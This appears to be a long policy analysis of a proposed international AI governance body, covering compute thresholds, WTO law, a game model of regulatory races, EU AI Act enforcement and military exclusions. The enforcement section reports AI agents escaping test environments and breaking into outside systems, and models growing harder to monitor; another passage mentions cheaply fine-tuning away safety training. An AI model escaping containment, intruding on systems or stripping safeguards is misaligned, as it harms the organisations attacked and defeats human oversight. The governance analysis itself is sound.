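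Training runs have grown just as much. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months before the proposal appeared, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the proposed threshold of 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the threshold. A limit of that size would now cover many models well behind the frontier.

That might suggest raising the number, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, building a model as capable as one that needed a licence in 2023 would cost about a thirtieth as much after three years. The threshold is becoming too low to single out the leaders, while also becoming too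 high to catch everything once considered dangerous. Trager and colleagues do say that regulators would have to adjust it, and that total computing speed may be a better measure of a data centre than the number of chips.

Reasonable thresholds can differ widely, as EU law shows. Gomes explains that the law presumes a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The IAIO figure lies between the two.

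Training thresholds deal poorly with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, often for a special task. Gomes reports that researchers undermined the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The proposed licence would require developers to guard against harmful fine-tuning, which is possible while a model stays on their servers but much harder once anyone can download the weights.

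Rules on training also leave out much of what happens when people run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), which focuses on that stage, considers FATF's system the closest parallel, ahead of aviation safety reporting and the monitoring of medicines after sale. Like money, AI use can move to places or channels with less supervision. The data centre licence covers part of this problem, but people can run a small model on a laptop without a licensed data centre.

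### Why the IAIO would not inspect the leading firms

An inspector who wants to know whether a frontier model is safe may need to see how the firm made it, which can include its algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings. If international staff had access to this information, some of it would probably reach rival firms or governments through a careless conversation, a spy or a hacked database.

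In the IAIO design, each leading state's own regulator would inspect its firms and give the IAIO only the information it needs for certification. Trager and colleagues call these regulators a "firewall". Smaller states that could not afford such an agency could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them.

This protects secrets but makes the monitoring less credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency to the company that inspects a building's lifts and said that a sign saying the owner had done the inspection might not be as convincing. They use the remark to support international monitoring for states that choose it, but it applies more strongly to the leading states, which would not choose it. The firms most capable of building something dangerous would answer to governments that want them to succeed,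 while outsiders might inspect less advanced firms elsewhere.

Some secrets could leak through the standards even if no foreign inspector entered a laboratory. Suppose a firm discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, and its home regulator asks the IAIO to cut the licensing threshold by the same proportion. Other governments would learn from the request that such a method exists, though not how it works, which would help them decide where to spend research money. If the regulator keeps quiet, the threshold stays too high, although that may do little harm until the method spreads to other countries.

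Many standards would not raise this problem. Testing whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, for example, requires little knowledge of how the developer trained it. For harder cases, Trager and colleagues use the IAEA's handling of intelligence from its members as a model. Few IAEA staff see the intelligence, those who do sign nondisclosure agreements, and a state can brief the director general privately. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed, though other states would have less reason to accept it. The researchers expect these measures to help but not to fully solve the problem.

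### A diagnostic tool at the border

Suppose Japan and Brazil both hold certificates. A Brazilian company wants to sell Japanese hospitals software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. It built the software by downloading a general model from a developer in an uncertified state and fine-tuning it on medical images. Under the import rule, Japan would have to refuse the product, no matter how good the software is or how well Brazil supervises the company.

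To apply that rule, the Japanese authorities would need to know:

- which models the company used, including any that an outside supplier built into a component;
- where and when each model was trained, and whether that state held a certificate then or only later;
- whether the company has replaced or retrained a model since the last check;
- whether the software runs in the hospital or on a server in another country.

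The product reveals little of this. Testers can measure how often the software misses a tumour, but its answers don't reliably show which model it is built on. *Trading Artificial Intelligence*, by Ciuriak and Rodionova, describes testing AI from the outside as more of a workaround than a solution, even for judging quality. The authorities would depend mostly on the company's records, and the company might depend on its suppliers'.

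The timber trade has a partial answer. Certified and uncertified planks can look identical, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies each business that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues mention this method and note that digital marking can help to track software. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that each use of an AI system have a digitally signed certificate that a port or hospital could look up. The certificate would state what the system may do, when permission expires and whether anyone has revoked it, and would include a digital fingerprint of the audit file. The fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered the file, but not that the auditors' statements in it were true.

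A customs officer may never see the product. If the software comes inside a scanner, customs can hold the scanner. If the hospital downloads it, or sends images to a server in Brazil, customs has nothing to hold, and the medical device regulator or the hospital's buyers would have to do the check. This is not a big departure from current practice, since Ciuriak and Rodionova note that AI inside machinery has so far reached markets largely under the rules for that type of machinery. The check would work better for hospitals, which buy through formal channels, than for people downloading a free app.

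Regulators would have to decide how broadly to word the rule. In one place, Trager and colleagues would require any AI "involved in product development" to come from a certified jurisdiction. Taken literally, that would exclude the tumour software if a programmer had used an uncertified coding assistant to design its menus, and almost no company could prove it had complied. A narrower rule could cover only models that run in the final product, but a company could get around it by using an uncertified model to generate training examples for a new one and selling the new model as its own.

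### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against one another's goods and services. Trager and colleagues argue that AI trade bans are, at first sight, compatible with these promises for three reasons. The WTO's general exceptions permit measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Its security exceptions permit measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade allows safety requirements and favours those based on international standards, which an IAIO could supply.

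The general exceptions come with a necessity test. A WTO panel weighs the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and asks whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of preventing AI disasters but accept that how much the controls contribute to that goal, and whether there are milder alternatives, depends on how the controls are designed. For the tumour software, Brazil could suggest the obvious alternative of testing the software and letting it in if it passes.

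A WTO dispute over shrimp suggests how such an argument might go. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the US applied the ban, partly because it excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. The US made the scheme more flexible, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. A scheme that certifies countries can therefore survive a challenge under trade law. But an IAIO regime might need to admit demonstrably safe products from uncertified states, and each product admitted this way would reduce the pressure on that state's government.

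The security exceptions are narrower than they look. In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that it could review whether the circumstances listed in the exception, such as an emergency in international relations, actually existed. But governments would have a reason to define security broadly. Ciuriak and Rodionova suggest that because AI is dual-use, the security issues it raises may have no clear limit.

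The argument based on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has gaps too. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to the scanner but not to a diagnostic service on a Brazilian server. It also defines an international standards body as one open to at least all WTO members. An IAIO open only to a few aligned states might not qualify, and its standards would then carry less legal weight.

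Scientific uncertainty is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that under the precautionary principle, states may adopt protective measures before the science is settled, and that developers should have to show that their products are safe. It accepts that states applying the principle must still meet their trade obligations.

A state that loses a WTO dispute can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the US has blocked the appointment of judges. This makes trade law less likely to stop an AI import ban and less useful to a small country that loses its certificate for political reasons.

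### Other institutions that could do the job

The IAEA is the best-known alternative model. It sends its own inspectors, which would answer Blix's objection. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the agency works with the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences, and that the IAEA relied partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers to detect secret programmes in Iraq and Iran.

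A clear advantage of conditional market access is that a state that left the IAIO would lose trade without any vote in the Security Council. The IAEA's advantage is that its inspectors can check a government's claims themselves, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they check only the states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to work in the states where the frontier firms are based, which means asking the most powerful states to accept inspections they avoided in the nuclear case.

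Ho and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the IAIO proposal, describe two institutions that would not police anyone. A scientific panel, like the one for climate change, would try to establish where experts agree about AI's risks. A joint laboratory, modelled on the CERN physics centre, would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The panel could help an IAIO write its standards, and the UN General Assembly has already decided to create such a panel. The laboratory might produce better tests, but firms could refuse it access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. A laboratory that did all frontier development would reduce competition far more, if governments could persuade companies to give up that work.

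A club of aligned states is the alternative most similar to the IAIO. Its members could agree quickly and would be more willing to share secrets, but states left outside would have less reason to respect its rules. The two may differ little at first, since Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major players could found the IAIO and use trade to draw in the rest.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that many scholars support combining features of several institutions rather than relying on one to do everything, and that some expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies.

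### Later proposals

Since 2023, researchers have mostly borrowed pieces of the IAIO design or looked for stronger forms of control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, from 2025, takes registries, certification and matching national laws from bodies such as FATF and the WTO. But it aims to make a complete pause on frontier training possible, and it argues that this requires a binding treaty with inspections because the temptation to cheat is too strong. Gomes prefers an institution closer to the IAEA, with chips that can report whether a training run is authorised. Such chips would address the problem of small modified models better than a training threshold does, but the older chips already in use would lack the feature.

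Other proposals differ mainly over who should be in charge. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) puts the United Nations at the centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the IAIO proposal, led it jointly with the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026) calls for the EU to lead. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

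The choice of leader would affect which penalties are available. The EU could close its large market and, through the Netherlands, has some control over chipmaking equipment, but it has little of the world's AI computing power. The United States could deny access to both its market and its chips, though other states might then see the certificate as an instrument of American policy. A UN body would have a better claim to represent all states, but its members would struggle to agree on export controls. The World Internet Conference report describes such controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that makes cooperation harder, while Trager and colleagues count them among the regime's main incentives.

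## Would it stop a race to the bottom in civilian AI?

The threat of a closed market can stop governments from weakening their AI rules only if they would lose more from being shut out than they would gain from weaker rules. A simple game with made-up numbers shows when that is true.

### Two states and a closed market

Suppose states A and B each choose between strict and lax AI rules. The payoffs below are illustrative and stand for everything a government cares about, from public safety to tax revenue. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

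| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A is lax** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B is strict, A gets 10 from strict rules and 12 from lax ones, because some AI companies move to the state with laxer rules. If B is lax, A gets 7 from strict rules and 8 from lax ones. A does better with lax rules either way, and so does B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 8 each, although they would each get 10 if both were strict.

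Suppose a strict state shuts a lax one out of its market, which lowers the lax state's payoff by 4. A state that is lax while the other is strict then gets 12 − 4 = 8, so it would rather be strict and get 10. But if both states are lax, neither excludes the other, and each still prefers 8 to the 7 it would get by tightening its rules alone. Exclusion can therefore keep both states strict, but it can't make them strict if both start out lax.

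This is why the regime needs a founding group of large markets that tighten their rules together, so that the next state to decide has something to lose. The founders do not have to be certain that the others will be strict. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules give A an average of 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + 3*p*, while lax rules give it 8 whatever B does. A should therefore choose strict rules if *p* is greater than 1/3.

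So far, the strict state has always noticed when the other was lax. In practice it might not. Being lax while the other state is strict brings a gain of 2 (12 instead of 10), so the threat works only if

chance of detection × cost of exclusion > 2.

If an excluded state loses 4, the threat of exclusion works only when the chance of detection is better than one half. If the chance were only one in ten, the loss would have to be more than 20, which is twice what a state gets when both are strict. Poor detection also makes it harder to form the founding group. If a strict state catches a lax one three times out of four, A will be strict only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be strict.

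The game leaves out the cost to the state that closes its market. If other governments expect that state to back down to avoid the cost, they will take its threat less seriously, which has the same effect as a lower chance of detection.

The gain from lax rules is also disputed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments greatly overestimate it. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear. He also cites a US government pilot in which 67 per cent of participants said that a risk management framework had streamlined their work. If the payoff from lax rules were 9 instead of 12, two strict states would stay strict without penalties.

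The point about short-lived leads is good, but the pilot tested a voluntary framework, so it is weak evidence about binding rules for frontier models. A government that wrongly expects a payoff of 12 will also act the same way as one that correctly expects it. Abiri himself describes how officials and companies in both the United States and China use the rivalry between the two countries, including its national security aspects, to argue for weaker rules.

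### Can exclusion hurt enough, and can anyone detect cheating?

Exclusion costs a state less if its companies sell mostly at home. Suppose the cost is 4 for a state whose AI companies earn half their revenue in the markets that might close. If they earned only a quarter there, the cost might be about 2, and even certain detection would not deter that state. The United States and China are the obvious examples of states with large home markets. They also make most of the leading models, so a country that shut them out would have few good replacements.

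The threat can still work on companies when it does not work on their government. An American developer may want European customers enough to follow European rules, whatever Washington thinks of them. But Washington can retaliate on the company's behalf. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a digital competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

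**Models reached over the internet.** A regulator can easily find a foreign chatbot that advertises to its citizens and takes their money, but it struggles to find out whether the developer skipped the safety tests. Some people would also get around an internet ban. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. If employers cannot enforce such a ban on their own staff, a government would have trouble enforcing one on a whole population.

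A ban that some users evade can still cost the developer money, because banks and hospitals will not sign contracts for an illegal service. Italy showed in 2023 that one medium-sized country could get a company to change its product. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Those changes cost little, however, and a company might hold out much longer against a demand to delay a new model by six months.

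Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A developer that gives its model away may lose little revenue if a market excludes it, and regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted more than two million of them. Gomes warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push users towards channels with no oversight.

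EU rules cover the original developer of a powerful open-weight model but seldom the people who modify it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the change would have to use over 3 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power. Gomes describes an attack that did this to an OpenAI model with ten examples.

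Regulators can still act against companies that sell products built on an unapproved model, and they can press websites to stop hosting it. These measures would keep the model out of most commercial software but would not stop a criminal who already has a copy.

A company can use its best model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He is most concerned about developers using such models to build more capable ones. Outsiders have little chance of detecting this, and a developer can't lose the market for a model it doesn't sell.

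Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use, but he argues that it does unless a company develops and uses the system solely for scientific research. However, one of the main provisions he relies on concerns systems that a developer supplies "for own use in the Union", which fits use in a Dublin office much better than use in a San Francisco office.

A regulator could reach secret models by making the sale of any model depend on how the company handles all its models. Most frontier developers have products on sale and would lose a lot if they were barred from selling them. This would not work on a government laboratory or a company that is funded by investors and sells nothing.

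Frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips whether they sell a model, give it away or keep it to themselves, so cutting off their supply makes exclusion a stronger penalty in cases where closing a market would do little. Large training runs are also easier to detect because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training among other computing work with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres that cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

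An international agreement would need something more reliable, such as tamper-resistant chips that count their own operations. The same paper cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty that depended on them would have to wait five and a half to eight years, and by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

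Chip controls would also be hard to apply to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. Its dependence on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage in principle, but both rely heavily on American military protection. People can also modify small open-weight models on chips they already own.

### The EU AI Act as a real test

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a working market access rule for AI. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, though it excludes military uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it offers the model as a download, through a cloud service or through a connection to other companies' software.

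The Act regulates companies and their models, whereas the proposed IAIO would assess states. An American developer that complies with the Act can sell in Europe even if American law is weak. The Act's effects can therefore show whether market access changes what companies do, but the Act puts no direct pressure on a foreign government to improve its regulator.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to:

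1. demand documents and information from a developer;
2. require access to a model in order to test it;
3. ask the developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
4. impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's power over market access is less direct than an airline ban. Under *Article 93*, it "may request" that a developer withdraw a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101*. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to €600 million. It might accept the fine if a few months' lead were worth more, so losing its European customers is probably the greater threat.

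The EU has also given companies more time. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The amendments that delayed these rules also ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

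#### Enforcement so far

The first big test came in July 2026, before the Commission's powers took effect, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. According to Mondaq, others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

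In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. In the same article, a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

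The European Commission has acted quickly, but it has not yet imposed a penalty on a frontier developer under these powers. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will. The Commission describes dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers if dialogue fails.

The incidents also show how well the EU can detect problems. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), which suggests that the reporting rules, or the companies' fear of breaking them, had some effect. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*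 (2026), she adds that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Companies in that position may fail to report incidents because they have not noticed them.

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It relies heavily on what companies tell it, including how much computing power they used in training. Uuk summarises an open letter in which researchers and campaign groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check such claims itself. The Commission is already working on its own secure test environments (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*), and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially useful for systems that companies use only internally, since outside testers cannot examine a model they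 do not know exists.

The incidents also raise a legal problem, because they happened during testing. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not cover testing itself but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the EU's courts rejected the official's reading, the Commission could have trouble penalising some of the most alarming AI incidents so far.

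### Do companies take EU rules abroad?

Supporters of market access rules hope that companies will follow a big market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It happens when a company wants access to the EU and finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

Some of Europe's AI rules should have more effect abroad than others. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, American customers who use the same model benefit too. But a company can easily show a label to users in France and hide it from users in Texas. The rules most relevant to a race to the bottom on safety are mostly hard to confine to one region.

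Some evidence suggests that companies accept these rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Soares notes that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show in some other way that it does.

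Signing the code is not evidence that a company changed its behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they may have been agreeing to much of what they already did. The code could still be useful, because a company that wanted to drop its own policy during a race would find it harder to drop a legal obligation.

Microsoft and Facebook both wanted to stay in Europe, but they responded differently to the EU's new data protection law in 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which put them beyond the law's reach.

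Some companies hold products back instead. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its new models that handle both images and text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the EU's digital competition law. These cases show that a large company can do without some European business for months, which weakens the threat of exclusion from the EU market. But the disputes mostly concerned privacy and competition, so they do not show that AI safety rules drive companies away.

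Companies also try to change the rules. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The later delay for high-risk systems gave them part of what they wanted, though the Commission had another reason for it, because the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect on time, which suggests that lobbying had less effect on the part of the law that covers frontier AI.

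Foreign governments have copied parts of the EU's approach, but sometimes with much weaker penalties. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts extra duties on high-impact uses and very large models, and requires big foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

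European rules probably make large developers document and test their models more consistently. The evidence does not show that they would make a developer give up a lead over a serious competitor, and no company has yet had to make that choice under the Act.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's rules for frontier models. President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

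California went ahead anyway with Senate Bill 53, which since January 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state. Pistillo points out that the law also explicitly requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the EU AI Act does not clearly do. Many of the leading American developers are based in California, so they cannot easily avoid the law by staying out of the state's market.

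The California law has much weaker penalties, at most $1 million per violation. That may be enough to make a company file its reports, but it is tiny compared with the value of launching a frontier model early. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026).

At the federal level, the White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it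 as legally unenforceable.

Good auditors could make it easier to detect a company that cuts corners. But the accord attaches no legal penalty to what they find, so a company would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Some companies might care a great deal about that risk, but it is a weak safeguard against a rival that doesn't. Developers outside the accord have not made its commitments.

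China already uses binding AI rules to control access to its market. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The authorities can order technical measures against foreign services that do not comply. Rules for AI that imitates human companions followed in July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some features before those rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

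China shows that a state can enforce AI rules over the internet if it is willing to control the internet closely. But its 2023 rules exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public, and the rules are in large part meant for political control of content. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who considers China's AI regulation "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back Chinese companies. A government can therefore strictly control what chatbots tell its citizens while doing much less about how developers test their most powerful models.

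For now, the EU is the only one of the three large markets with broad, enforceable safety rules for frontier models, so it is roughly in the position of the strict state facing lax ones. Its decision to delay some of the Act fits the game's prediction, though unfinished standards also explain it. Japan, Britain, South Korea and others could join the EU to make exclusion from their combined market more expensive. Exclusion would hurt American companies much more than Chinese companies that sell mainly at home or give their models away.

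American policy could also change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered an opening but would take time. A new federal law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

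## Where do existing laws and treaties exclude military use?

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes a European army's targeting software, even though the EU can fine an American company for breaking the Act. Aviation and shipping treaties had similar exclusions long before AI, but some of those treaties still leave armed forces with duties towards civilians.

### Aircraft and warships

Article 3(a) and (b) of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation exclude military, customs and police aircraft. According to a 1994 ICAO study, a plane's owner and markings matter only as evidence of how a state is using it, so the same plane can be civil on one flight and military on the next.

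Governments had tried a technical test first. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, so the Allies needed to tell military planes from civil ones. Three expert committees independently concluded that any measure that prevented the conversion of civil aviation to military use would also harm civil aviation. The Allies insisted on rules anyway, and in 1922 they adopted nine, based on features such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil planes turned out to meet the criteria for military planes, and governments later abandoned the rules.

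Experts were right that military and civil aircraft were the same technology, and critics now say the same of military and civilian AI. Countries still agreed on a civil aviation treaty because its drafters stopped trying to classify the aircraft themselves.

A test based on use leads to disputes. In February 1986 Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials. Israel argued that the plane was a state aircraft. Libya produced the plane's civil registration and airworthiness certificates, and ICAO's council condemned Israel. The ICAO study lists eleven factors to consider in such cases, including the cargo, the crew and the secrecy of the flight, and gives none of them a fixed weight.

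The convention does place some limits on military aircraft. Article 3(d), which began as a Swedish amendment, requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue rules for their own state aircraft. Each government still writes the rules for its air force. The United States, for example, lets military pilots depart from normal international flight procedures over the high seas in conditions such as clear weather, or when radar is good enough to keep them away from other planes. ICAO does not certify that an air force is meeting the due regard requirement.

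In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The next year ICAO's members adopted a stronger duty, Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It needed 102 ratifications and had only 70 after nine years, according to the ICAO study. It took effect in 1998.

A treaty on civil aviation can restrict what armed forces do to civil aviation, even though it does not regulate the armed forces themselves. A similar rule for AI might require an army to keep its hacking agents out of hospitals and power grids, but let the army decide how to build and test those agents.

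The 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea exempts "ships of war and troopships" unless a particular rule expressly covers them (Chapter I, Regulation 3). The 1972 collision regulations, by contrast, apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships, since warships can collide with civilian ships too. The main treaty on pollution from ships exempts warships, but Article 3(3) requires states to ensure that these ships comply as far as is reasonable and practicable.

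### Money for weapons

FATF's recommendations contain no comparable exemption for armed forces, because they do not regulate military spending. They do cover the financing of proliferation, meaning the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Recommendation 7 requires states to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed for their part in proliferation. Since 2020, Recommendation 1 has also required states and banks to assess the risk that someone will evade those sanctions.

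FATF therefore deals with a bank that moves money for a company secretly buying missile parts for North Korea, but not with a parliament that triples its army's AI budget.

FATF can interfere with a government's own weapons programme in this way only after the Security Council has acted. The five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto sanctions against themselves. An autonomous drone armed with ordinary explosives would also fall outside Recommendation 7, however advanced its software.

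### What the AI laws leave out

The EU AI Act's military exclusion grew during negotiations. The European Commission's original proposal excluded systems developed or used "exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by ECNL, a legal organisation that works with civil society groups. The final Article 2(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU, excludes systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to the work of both public and private bodies, and it also covers systems not sold or put into service in the EU if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes.

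The European Commission's website describes the systems exempt from the EU AI Act as those "exclusively designed" for military purposes. The exemption in the Act is broader and can also cover an army's use of a system designed for civilians.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence. The exclusion comes almost word for word from the organisation's 1949 statute, which keeps defence out of all its work. Article 3(2) separately allows states not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

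UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. Neither body can impose rules, so excluding military use gives armies no new legal freedom. But governments have ruled out the panel, which was the obvious forum for an agreed scientific assessment of military AI. The General Assembly discusses military AI separately, including in talks on autonomous weapons.

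Article 4(2) of South Korea's AI law excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security. A presidential decree specifies which systems qualify, so the executive has more control over the exclusion's scope than the wording of the law alone suggests.

The August 2026 study *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that comparable exclusions "recur across the sample". This is good evidence that such exclusions are common, but the researchers mention them to explain why they left defence out of their study, and did not compare their wording or count how many of the twenty jurisdictions have one. They add that governments often keep their rules on defence AI unpublished, so an outsider who finds no rule cannot tell whether one exists.

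### Purpose, user or the state's own judgement

| Text | What falls outside | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 3 | Aircraft in military, customs or police service | How the state uses the aircraft |
| Safety of life at sea convention, Chapter I, Regulation 3 | Warships and troopships | The type of ship |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Purpose, whoever the user is |
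| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | National defence | Subject matter |
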